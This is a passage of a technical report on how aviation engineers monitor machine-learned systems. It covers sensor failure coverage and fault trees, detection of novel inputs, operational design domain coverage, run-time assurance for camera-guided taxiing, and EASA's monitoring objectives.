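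Designers can also block an alert in phases of flight where it would distract the crew dangerously or tell them nothing useful. This choice is awkward for a landing camera, because in the last seconds before touchdown an unnecessary alert is most disruptive and an undetected error leaves the least time to recover. If the alerting system fails and its alerts interfere with flying, the crew must be able to silence them. The FAA requires that they cannot do this by accident or out of habit, and does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main method.

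## What evidence shows that a monitor covers the ways inputs can go wrong?

The hazard formula uses a single figure for the chance that a monitor misses an unfit input. A monitor catches some kinds of fault far more easily than others, so engineers calculate that figure for a sensor from the failure modes listed in the FMEA.

### From a list of failures to a coverage figure

This invented table lists four ways an angle-of-attack sensor can fail:

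| Failure mode | Failures per million hours | Share detected | Undetected per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of signal | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| Bias (a constant error) | 30 | 99% | 0.3 |
| Frozen value | 15 | 90% | 1.5 |
| Spikes | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 95.7% | 4.3 |

Coverage is the rate of detected failures divided by the rate of all failures, or 95.7/100. Spikes make up 5% of all failures but 58% of the undetected ones, so better spike detection would raise coverage the most.

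Coverage is always measured against a goal. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues count only failures that could defeat a stated goal, such as keeping the crew alive. A small sensor bias might be harmless to stall protection but not to an automatic landing, so the same monitor can have a different coverage figure for each. Real lists of failures are also much longer than four rows. Engineers identified over 16,000 failure modes for NASA's Space Launch System rocket. Many of these have the same effect on the vehicle, so the engineers could group them into about 1,300 scenarios and then into just over 100 cases for analysis.

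A fault tree combines the table with failures of the monitor itself. It starts from the unwanted event and works down to the causes:

```
wrong value used without an alarm
  EITHER the sensor fails and the working monitor misses it
  OR, in this order:
     1. the monitor fails silently
     2. the sensor fails in a way the monitor would have caught
```

The first branch contributes 4.3 events per million hours. For the second, suppose the monitor fails silently once in 100,000 hours and a test every 100 hours would reveal the failure. The monitor is then out of action 10⁻⁵ × 50, or 0.05%, of the time on average, which adds only about 0.05 events per million hours. The order of the failures matters, as in the example that PTC's *Figure D10* takes from ARP4761, the industry's guide to safety assessment methods. If the monitor fails after the sensor has raised its alarm, the sensor fault has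 already been detected.

However, the test may not exercise the whole monitor. PTC's *Figure D15* describes an ARP4761 example in which testing verifies only 95% of the monitor's operation. If the other 5% of monitor failures stay hidden for an aircraft's life of 50,000 hours, they add about 1.2 events per million hours, about 26 times as many as come from failures the test can find. The total is then about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, which would be acceptable for a major failure but is 55 times the limit for a hazardous one.

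The analysis should also include false alarms, since each one can trigger a response to a failure that does not exist. In *A Probabilistic Method for Certifying Analytically Redundant Systems*, Hu and Seiler (2013) include both false alarms and missed detections as basic events in the fault tree.

### What the sum leaves out

The coverage calculation leaves out any failure mode that is missing from the list. Suppose the sensor sometimes labels another quantity's value as its own, five times per million hours, and the monitor never notices. The table still gives a coverage of 95.7%, but the true figure is 95.7/105, or 91.1%, and the true rate of undetected failures is 9.3 per million hours instead of 4.3. At stricter targets, even very rare unlisted failures matter, since one per ten million hours would be enough to reach the limit for a hazardous condition.

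A failure analysis can miss a way that inputs go wrong, as the supplier's analysis did before Qantas flight 72. The FAA recommends using a fault tree to work down from the unwanted event, as well as working up from the parts, because the tree can help analysts see where to look for an obscure failure that could defeat the design.

Detection percentages can also mislead. A frozen vane is fairly easy to detect while the aircraft manoeuvres but very hard in steady cruise, so a 90% detection rate is an average over some assumed mix of flight phases. Where safety depends on the crew responding to an indication, the FAA asks the manufacturer to verify that the sensors and logic will always detect the situation, considering different causes, flight phases, operating conditions and environments.

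### Why novelty has no parts list

A novel input is defined only by what it is not, so it has no parts for an engineer to work through, as a sensor does.

Johnson and colleagues identify the same problem in anomaly detection. Direct checks are generally better at finding known failures. The main purpose of anomaly detection is to find failures that nobody predicted, so a list of known failures cannot measure how well it does this. Johnson and colleagues suggest feeding the detector every mathematically possible combination of values and counting how many it flags. That might be feasible for a few air data quantities, but a small colour image with 3,072 values at 256 levels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions, nearly all of which look like noise. Even where the count is feasible, it gives no probabilities, because nobody knows how often each combination occurs.

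Developers therefore test a learned detector on the kinds of novelty they can think of and obtain. Suppose a detector catches 98% of foggy scenes, 95% of blurred ones and 80% of snowy ones, an average of 91%. If 80% of the novel scenes in service are snowy and the rest are split equally between fog and blur, the detector catches 83% of them. If these three kinds, in the same proportions, make up only half of the novel scenes in service, the detector could catch anywhere from 42% to 92% of the total, depending on how it handles the other half, which the tests did not cover.

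### Fault injection and hazard catalogues

Fault injection means putting a known fault into the data and recording whether the monitor detects it. It can fill in the "share detected" column of the table, but not the list of faults or their rates.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents what may be the most complete public tool for simulating vehicle sensor faults. It has 94 routines for corrupting recorded camera, lidar and radar data, sorted by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, or several causes acting together. Most faults have four levels of severity. The tool inserts faults in bursts and labels every corrupted frame, so a tester can measure the detection rate and delay for each class of fault.

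Some of these faults produce images with nothing visibly wrong. One routine repeats the last good camera frame, and another delivers frames up to 0.8 seconds late. For such faults, Possenti and colleagues recommend checking time stamps and frame order.

They also caution that the tool's results are "sensitivity evidence" and not quantitative safety figures, because nobody has calibrated its severity levels against damaged sensors. A detector's detection rate in a test can be very different from its rate in service. Suppose a detector catches 20% of mild faults, 60% of moderate ones, 95% of severe ones and all extreme ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 69%. If 70% of real faults are mild, 20% moderate, 8% severe and 2% extreme, the rate in service is 36%.

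Another gap is that the tool has only three routines for combined camera faults. Its 38 routines for single camera faults could form 703 pairs, though many of these are probably unimportant. A detector designed for single faults may miss a cracked lens that also fogs up.

Suites of corrupted images, such as the fog and blur in the runway experiment, work in the same way, with the same limits.

A hazard catalogue helps list the ways inputs can go wrong. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out a failure mode and effects analysis of a car camera's lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, then checked the literature for anything they had missed. They listed 26 kinds of failure, including dead pixels and salt water. But they lacked the reference data to rate each failure's risk credibly, so the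 list doesn't provide a coverage figure. To learn which failures matter, they injected them into the images fed to six object detectors and measured how far performance dropped. These tests show how much harm a failure does when it happens, but not how often it happens.

The catalogue has also grown. Ceccarelli and Secci added lens flare to their image library after its first version, and the 2026 taxonomy includes late frames, which their list of 26 does not. Comparing the two lists can reveal what one of them omits, but it can't show how much is still missing from both.

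### Holding out conditions and collecting field data

Testers can get closer to real novelty by leaving a whole condition out of training. For example, they might train the model and detector without any images of snow and then test whether the detector flags snowy landings. The test images are real, and nobody has tuned the detector on them. Christensen and colleagues did something similar when they removed a region from their collision-avoidance data.

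In such a test, each condition counts roughly as one trial, however many pictures it contains. If a detector catches all of 20 held-out conditions, its chance of missing a new one could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the conditions the detector will meet, which they are not, because someone had to think of, find and film each one. Developers also normally include the held-out conditions in the final training, so they deploy a different detector from the one they tested.

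Field data are the only direct evidence of how often things go wrong. The FAA usually accepts satisfactory service history as part of the evidence for a system whose failure would be major, if the manufacturer identifies how the system differs from the earlier one and explains why the earlier one's history still applies. Retraining a learned detector creates such a difference, and it may be hard to argue that the old history still applies.

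Field data also have to include inputs the detector accepted, because a miss raises no alarm to review. Checking a random sample of accepted pictures would reveal common misses, but a kind of scene seen once in 10,000 landings would probably not appear in a sample of 1,000.

### Showing that data fill the operational design domain

Developers can try to show that their data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) instead of listing every unusual input. This can reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs the detector has to catch, but it does not measure how well the detector catches them.

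Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a procedure with five steps:

1. Combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical to safety.
4. Divide each parameter's range into bins, with smaller bins where safety is more sensitive.
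5. List every remaining combination of bins and check that the data include at least one example of each.

The requirement is

coverage = combinations with data / combinations required = 1.

The researchers tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time until the aircraft are closest (60 bins) and the previous advice (9 values), which together give about 55 million combinations. Dropping the previous advice and holding the other aircraft in level flight reduced this to 192,000.

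They then removed encounters that could not become dangerous in time. An aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a vertical gap of under 100 feet counts as a near collision. With τ seconds left, only relative altitudes up to about

100 + 53τ feet

can still lead to one. At ten seconds this is 633 feet, so the procedure does not require data for a gap of 1,000 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

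These two rules cut the list to 76,416 combinations. The researchers' 1.97 million rows of simulated data from earlier work covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. This shows that a large dataset can leave most of an ODD empty. It is weak evidence about VerticalCAS, because nobody had designed the simulations to fill the ODD. The procedure also lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

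The result depends heavily on what the researchers left out. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed because the existing simulations had never varied it. Restoring its 32 bins would lower the coverage before the two rules are applied from 3.36% to about 0.1%. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also debatable, since wrong advice could make the aircraft converge.

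Even full coverage would not show that the model gives the right advice. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one example per combination shows only that someone tested that combination. They add that the method covers the named inputs and not the network's internal features, where two quite different inputs may look alike.

Data can also fill the ODD in the wrong proportions. A companion paper, by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compares the data for each parameter with a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

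D = Σ P log(P/Q),

where P is the share of data that a bin should hold and Q is the share it does hold. D is zero for a perfect match, and the paper treats 0.5 or more as a failure. The relative altitudes filled 89.65% of their bins but scored 1.04, because most of them lay within 500 feet of zero and the target spread them across 2,800 feet on either side.

The choice of target may partly explain that failure. The researchers had assumed a normal distribution, and they note that real encounters concentrate at small relative altitudes. EASA asks for representative data but sets no numerical thresholds, so a developer has to justify both the target and the pass mark. The usual chi-squared test didn't help because, with so many rows, it rejected even the data on time to closest approach, which matched their target almost perfectly.

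### Six categories of data

ODD coverage assumes that engineers have named the right parameters. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, sort data in a way that allows for mistakes in the ODD itself. Their example is a model for use during take-off, with an ODD that covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 0 to 15,000 feet:

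| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | The same outlier, with 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
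| Novelty | Inside the stated limits, but a missing parameter would have excluded it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet, in air warmer than in the training data |

Some corner cases cannot occur, so they count as outliers. For example, an aircraft could be at Mach 0 at 15,000 feet only if it were on a runway at that altitude, and no such runway exists.

"Novelty" here covers only inputs that satisfy every stated limit, so it is narrower than "novel input" elsewhere. In the example, the ODD omits air temperature, which affects the Mach number at a given speed, so the model's output suits different conditions.

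Each category needs a different defence. A range check or an OOD detector can catch outliers. For inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the input with a dissimilar one, such as a second source of altitude. Novelty is the hardest to defend against, and they warn that a monitor may be unable to detect it. They argue that if engineers knew which feature to check, the ODD would already include it as a parameter.

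That argument is convincing for a monitor that receives only Mach number and altitude. It is weaker for images, because an image contains a lot of information that the ODD does not specify, such as the look of the runway surface.

An ODD can also be too narrow. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the stated limit of Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a monitor built to that limit would reject accurate data from normal flights. Engineers would discover this in service and could raise the limit to Mach 0.5. Because rejected inputs are easy to record and review, an ODD that is too narrow is much easier to correct than one that lacks a parameter.

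### Is an incomplete list better than no list?

Defenders of learned detectors can fairly object that the failure lists for conventional monitors are also incomplete. If an FMEA can miss an important failure, it seems unreasonable to reject a learned detector because nobody can list what it should catch.

The best reply is that people can inspect and correct a list of failures. In *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2024), NASA asks for a functional FMEA and a failure hypothesis, a statement of the failures that the design assumes, as evidence at design reviews. A reviewer can point out a failure missing from the list. After an incident, engineers can add the new failure, estimate its rate and recalculate the coverage of every monitor that has to detect it. If a learned detector misses an unusual runway, its developers can add pictures of that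 runway to the training set, but they cannot say which other runways the change covers.

Service records can also limit how many failures could come from modes missing from a sensor's list. If workshops find 112 failures per million hours and the table predicts 100, up to 12 may come from unlisted modes. If the monitor detects 95.7 of the predicted 100 and misses all 12 others, its coverage is still at least 95.7/112, or 85%. This limit is imperfect because an intermittent fault may leave no trace for the workshop to find. The method doesn't work for novel scenes because there is no comparable total.

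Engineers might still add a detector because it may catch failures nobody listed, but this benefit is hard to include in a safety analysis. They can calculate the coverage of listed faults with and without the detector, as the Space Launch System team did to decide which sensor checks were worth including. The detection rate for unlisted failures is unknown, so a cautious analyst enters zero. The detector's false alarms are measurable, however, and the analyst counts all of them against it. The analysis can therefore rate the aircraft as less safe with the detector, even if the detector prevents accidents nobody foresaw.

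## Should the monitor watch the inputs, the outputs or both?

Engineers can limit the harm from a learned model's errors, whatever their cause, without trying to catch every novel input. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks a less trusted function and switches to a safe alternative when necessary. The monitor usually checks the function's output or the aircraft's motion.

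*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify neural-network controllers. US Air Force F-16s already use run-time assurance without a learned model. An automatic system takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control once the path is clear.

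### The architecture

The main standard is F3269-21, or ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it for unmanned aircraft, but says it may also suit some uses on manned ones. The architecture has five parts:

| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, but lacks the usual aviation assurance, as with a learned model |
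| Input manager | Runs conventional checks on the data that the other trusted parts use |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects which function controls the aircraft |
| Switch | Passes on the output of the selected function only |
| Recovery function | Provides a trusted alternative, such as braking |

Suppose a learned model steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the monitor has a trigger threshold of 6 metres. One control cycle goes like this:

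1. The model estimates the aircraft's position from the latest image, and a controller turns the estimate into a steering command.
2. The input manager checks the satellite position, wheel speed and other data for range, format and consistency.
3. The safety monitor uses the checked data to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline.
4. If the distance is under 6 metres, the monitor selects the model's steering command. Otherwise, it selects the recovery function, which brakes.
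5. The switch sends the selected command to the aircraft, and the next cycle begins.

The monitor may return control to the model once the aircraft is back within the threshold. ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching. If the aircraft passes 10 metres, the run-time assurance system has failed.

The standard requires the safety monitor to check the complex function's output, the switch's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or some combination of these. The list does not include the model's inputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector could therefore be one of several monitors, but it would not meet the requirement by itself.

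The architecture protects the aircraft only in conditions where both a monitor and a recovery function work:

coverage = (conditions covered by any monitor) ∩ (conditions covered by any recovery function).

If the monitors cover 95% of the operating conditions and the recovery functions cover 90%, the system covers between 85% and 90%. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there. For example, a monitor that relies on satellite position might not work next to a tall terminal building.

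### The timing condition

Detection, switching and recovery must all finish before the aircraft leaves the safe region:

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_exit.

ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For a taxiing aircraft, it is easier to work in distances. An aircraft that moves at 5 metres per second and points 10° away from the runway's direction drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10°, or 0.87 metres per second. Suppose the monitor takes one second to confirm the problem, the switch takes 0.2 seconds, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second. The aircraft then needs 12.5 metres to stop, and its total sideways movement after crossing the threshold is

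0.87 × 1.2 + 12.5 × sin 10° = 1.0 + 2.2 = 3.2 metres.

With the threshold at 6 metres, the aircraft stops 9.2 metres from the centreline. That leaves 0.8 metres for errors in the monitor's measurement, which is not much for satellite navigation. At half the speed, the sideways movement is only 1.1 metres, which leaves 2.9 metres.

The condition also limits how long the persistence filter can be. This aircraft would drift 53 metres sideways during the 61-second filter from the glare example, which would put it well off the runway.

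### Monitoring the outputs

An output monitor doesn't have to define what counts as a novel input. If the aircraft is heading for the grass, the monitor can stop it without knowing whether the cause was a shadow, a software error or a mislabelled training image. But the monitor needs an independent way to tell that an output is unsafe.

Engineers can work out a safe envelope for a steering command from the runway's width and the aircraft's speed and braking. The output of a model that interprets a scene often has no such envelope. If the model outputs "no person on the runway", the monitor cannot check whether that is true from the output alone.

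Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, study a similar case, a hypothetical system that reads airport signs. The system would need only design assurance level (DAL) D if it read signs aloud to the pilot, but DAL A or B on an autonomous aircraft that navigates by the signs. If it reads taxiway "B" as "D", the output is still a valid taxiway name, so a format check would miss the error. A map of the airport's signs could expose it, provided the aircraft knows where it is.

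The main weakness of output monitoring is that a safe output is hard to define, according to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023). The paper discusses two partial remedies for perception models. One enlarges the box that a model draws around each detected object, by a factor based on how well its boxes matched the real objects during development. This helps if the box is slightly misplaced, but not if the model misses a person completely, because then there is no box to enlarge.

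The other remedy replaces an output with the worst-case value whenever the model is too uncertain. For a landing site, the worst case is that a person is present, so every replacement aborts a landing. The remedy also depends on the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which can be low even when the output is wrong.

### Monitoring the inputs

An input monitor can warn before the model makes an error. In the taxiing example, an aircraft that starts on the centreline takes 6.9 seconds to drift to the 6-metre threshold, but an input monitor could react to the first strange image. Early warning matters more for a landing decision, because if the model wrongly reports that no person is present, there may be no time to recover.

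However, an input monitor can reject images that the model reads correctly and accept images that the model misreads, as in the runway experiment. Fenn and colleagues add that it is hard to build a monitor for errors on familiar-looking inputs, because developers don't expect these errors.

Designers can also give the monitor its own sensor to detect conditions that degrade the model, such as poor light. This resembles the German Aerospace Center's checks on its drone's altitude and speed. This approach works only if engineers already know what those conditions are.

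### Two sets of taxiing experiments

TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental centreline tracker, is a common test case for these ideas. Its camera is on the right wing, and a conventional controller steers the aircraft using the network's estimates of position and heading error. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

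Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace on this taxiing task. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up the measured velocity over time | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When the satellite estimate is missing or less accurate |
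| Inertial | Adds up the measured acceleration over time | When both of the others are unavailable |

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. Over one minute, a constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces one of 18 metres. The computer-vision monitor can therefore reset the satellite estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available.

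The system compares both the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping position with the limits, then commands normal speed, a slower speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

The researchers used poorly trained networks to provoke errors. One network was trained only on morning images and run at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations used chosen cases, so they show that the architecture can catch such errors but not how reliably.

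In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu tested a similar camera-guided system in a flight simulator. They used a statistical tool called SYSAI, which chooses new simulations near the boundary between success and failure. In clear conditions at 9 am, they varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as a success if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. The 40-foot limit is about 12 metres, eight times the limit that Boeing set for TaxiNet.

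The success rate also depended on the time of day. With the 40-foot limit, it was satisfactory only from about 9 am to 1 pm. Earlier images were darker than those in the training set, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images.

The researchers then used these results to set limits for R2U2, a monitor that checks rules about how signals behave over time. Their examples include:

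- The network's heading output must stay between −10° and +10°, but the monitor ignores excursions shorter than two seconds.
- No more than three brief excursions may occur within 20 seconds.
- A heading error above 10° must fall to 8° or less within about ten seconds.
- The aircraft must cover 90% of the runway within five minutes.

The ten-second rule is slow, since an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a 10° heading error drifts 8.7 metres sideways in that time. More importantly, the first three rules check the network's own estimate of the heading error. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is perfectly aligned, it satisfies all three while the aircraft drifts off the runway. He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would add satellite positions and runway maps.

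Their work on a dirty lens is more promising. They placed a black square at different positions in the camera image and used SYSAI to map where it made the system fail. The square did no harm in many positions, but it caused failures near the horizon and near the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline.

The monitor uses a conventional algorithm to find blocked parts of the image, then uses the map to add up their risk. It raises an alarm only if the risk stays high. Unlike an ordinary OOD detector, it can ignore harmless dirt. The map applies to only one network and one kind of fault, so developers would have to repeat the analysis after retraining.

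### Comparison with a dissimilar source

Comparing a model's output with an independent measurement is the nearest equivalent of comparing redundant sensors. The monitor accepts the camera's position estimate only if

|camera position − satellite position| ≤ threshold.

As with angle-of-attack vanes, the threshold has to allow for normal differences. If the camera estimate can be off by 1.5 metres, the satellite position by 2 metres and the runway map by 0.5 metres, the threshold must be at least 4 metres. The comparison can therefore help keep the aircraft on the runway, but it cannot confirm that the aircraft is within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

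A satellite position accurate enough to check the model may not be accurate enough to replace it, because monitoring requires less accuracy than steering. The monitor can also stop the aircraft when its own data becomes too poor. Until then, the model can provide precise steering and a smoother ride. This argument is weaker for perception tasks, where the check may be as hard as the original task. One potential problem Cofer lists is that engineers may not be able to define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

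If the two sources disagree, a taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft on approach needs a third source or must abandon the landing.

A satellite receiver is a more independent check than the computer-vision monitor in Cofer's design. That monitor relies on detecting the centreline, so skid marks or fog could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

For the question of whether a person is on the runway, the second source could be a thermal camera. Suppose the ordinary camera system misses one person in 100 and the thermal one misses one in 20. If the misses are independent, both miss one person in 2,000. But if a fifth of the people whom the first system misses are hidden from both cameras, the combined rate is

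0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.0024,

or about one in 400. The aircraft would also have to abort whenever either system reported a person, so it would suffer the false alarms of both.

### Why similar models are weak voters

Checking a model with a second model costs much less than adding a second kind of sensor, but two models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the training set contains only morning images, neither model has learned to handle afternoon shadows. Both models also learn from the same labelling errors, and on the aircraft they receive the same image.

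Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong on a fraction p of images. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, a comparison between them misses this share of either model's errors:

p + ρ(1 − p).

With p = 5%, the comparison misses 5% of the errors if the models' errors are independent and 52.5% if their correlation is 0.5. The models are most likely to fail together on novel inputs, where the comparison matters most. A developer can measure the correlation on test images, but that figure may not hold for images unlike them.

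Models can complement each other if they have different weaknesses. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studied two networks for aircraft taxiing. The first performed better overall with a dirty lens, but dirt in certain places made it fail. The second was less sensitive to dirt. The runtime monitor, R2U2, switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those places, and to a trusted fallback if neither network is suitable. This depends on simulations having correctly identified the conditions in which each network works, so both could still fail in an unforeseen condition.

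### Combining monitors over several time scales

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes monitoring a model's inputs, internal states and outputs over three time scales. A present-time monitor checks the current values, a near-past monitor checks for patterns such as oscillation, and a near-future monitor extrapolates trends to predict whether they will soon cross a limit. Kaakai and Raffi argue that one wrong prediction cannot cause a hazardous event in a well-designed system, so the monitor should focus on errors that persist. This argument applies better to steering than it does to a single decision to land.

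They tested only a present-time input monitor, which checked the brightness and blur of weld photographs from a Renault factory. On an evaluation set of 11,000 images, it detected 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. That share would be higher in service if degraded images were rarer there. For horizontal blur, if half the test images were degraded, the results imply that the monitor flagged about 45% of the good ones. At that rate, if only 1% of images in service were blurred, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The test also did not measure whether the weld classifier misread the degraded images.

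The taxiing experiments cover the other two time scales. R2U2's limit on repeated excursions covers the recent past, and Cofer's predicted stopping position covers the near future.

The table shows what each kind of monitor could be expected to do on a camera-guided aircraft:

| Situation | OOD detector on inputs | Internal values | Output limits | Output history | Dissimilar source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
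| Unfamiliar image, wrong position | Often detects it | Sometimes detects it | Detects only implausible values | Detects jumps and oscillations | Detects large errors |
| Familiar image, wrong position | Misses it | Sometimes detects it | Detects only implausible values | Detects jumps and oscillations | Detects large errors |
| Unfamiliar image, correct position | False alarm | Possible false alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
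| Camera frozen on a normal image | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects a constant output | Detects it once the aircraft has moved enough |
| Person missed in a familiar scene | Misses it | Sometimes detects it | Misses it | Helps only if earlier images showed the person | Detects it if the second sensor sees the person |
| Satellite position wrong, model correct | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

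When several monitors can each stop the aircraft, their false alarms add up, as they did in the runway experiment. ASTM recommends setting the trigger threshold to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, but leaves that rate to each system's specification.

Designers can reduce the problem by letting different monitors trigger different actions. Cofer includes a fourth monitor, which checks whether the camera image is representative of the network's training data. It is meant to help the aircraft recover after the position monitors temporarily slow or stop it. A false alarm from the fourth monitor would therefore prolong an interruption instead of causing one. If it missed a novel image, the network might regain control too early, but the position monitors would still be checking where the aircraft was going.

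## What do EASA, SAE and EUROCAE ask for?

EASA, the European regulator, published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024 as guidance for companies that want approval for learned systems. One of the paper's objectives is that a system should be able to monitor its own inputs, whereas ASTM's run-time assurance standard leaves an input monitor optional. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the standards aircraft developers follow, are preparing a joint standard on how to develop such systems. The FAA has so far preferred to settle questions about learned systems one project at a time.

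### EASA's monitoring objectives

EASA describes an operational design domain (ODD) by a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution. The range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. An invented ODD for a landing camera might contain these entries:

| Parameter | Range | Expected distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.1 to 3 nautical miles | Even along the approach |
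| Light | Daylight or dusk | 90% daylight, 10% dusk |
| Visibility | At least 5 km in daylight, 8 km at dusk | Mostly above 10 km |

Four objectives in Issue 02 concern monitoring:

- **EXP-05:** the system can monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06:** it can monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** it can monitor whether the confidence in its outputs is at the specified level.
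- **EXP-08:** the results of all this monitoring are among the data that the system records.

A fifth objective, EXP-04, provides the confidence figure that EXP-07 needs. The developer may base this figure on measurements or on an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

EXP-06 is hard to meet because a model's performance is the difference between its output and the true value, which is usually unavailable in flight. The monitor can therefore only check that the output is plausible or compare it with a dissimilar source, such as a satellite position. Like every confidence score, the one in EXP-07 can be high when the network is wrong.

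EASA places these objectives in its chapter on explainability, as part of what engineers, authorities and accident investigators need to know about a system. The objectives require the ability to monitor, but none specifies what the system must do after an alarm. This may be because of where EASA places them.

Airlines can use the recorded data to check that their operations remain safe, developers can compare the system's behaviour in service with what they expected, and investigators can reconstruct an accident. EXP-08 covers only the monitors' results, which take up very little space. Keeping the pictures as well would be far more useful for finding missed detections, but a camera that takes 25 one-megabyte pictures a second produces 90 gigabytes an hour.

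Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-09 also apply again whenever a developer makes any of the four kinds of system change that EASA lists. For some other objectives, EASA lets developers reuse evidence from an earlier project, depending on what has changed.

### What does it mean to monitor a distribution?

The wording of EXP-05 allows two quite different monitors, one that checks whether a single input is out of range and one that checks the distribution of many inputs.

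One of them watches for drift over many flights. Suppose the landing model misreads 1% of approaches in daylight and 5% at dusk. With the mix in the ODD, its overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

If the airline then moves the aircraft to a winter schedule with 40% of its landings at dusk, the error rate rises to 2.6%. Every approach is still within the ranges, but the model no longer achieves the performance the developer demonstrated.

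The monitor has to count landings to notice this. Suppose it checks them in batches of 50 and raises an alarm if at least 12 were at dusk. If the landings are independent, it raises a false alarm on about 0.3% of batches with the expected mix and a correct alarm on more than 99% of batches with the new mix. An aircraft that lands four times a day takes nearly two weeks to fill a batch, so the alarm is useful to the engineers who maintain the model but comes much too late for the crew of any particular flight. EASA gives this kind of drift as an example of what developers should look for in the recorded data.

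The other kind of monitor scores each input as it arrives and rejects those that are very improbable under the expected distribution. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, or close to one. It could protect the flight in progress, but it would not detect a rise in dusk landings from 10% to 40% of the total, because no single dusk landing is improbable enough to reject.

EASA could mean either or both. Dario and colleagues treat ODD monitoring and OOD monitoring as separate tasks, and they count an image as an OOD threat only if it satisfies the ODD but differs from the training data. They also find the ODD poorly defined. Some engineers specify it through the aircraft's position, speed and weather, and others through properties of the image, and the two sets of boundaries do not always match. More fundamentally, developers often choose a learned model because they cannot fully specify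 the conditions it will face, so they may be unable to write down the domain whose limits they are meant to monitor under EXP-05.

Researchers are trying to fill this gap. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes processes for specifying an ODD in line with EASA's guidance. EASA also expects developers to show that they have verified the model across the whole ODD, and Stefani and colleagues developed their count of parameter combinations partly for that purpose.

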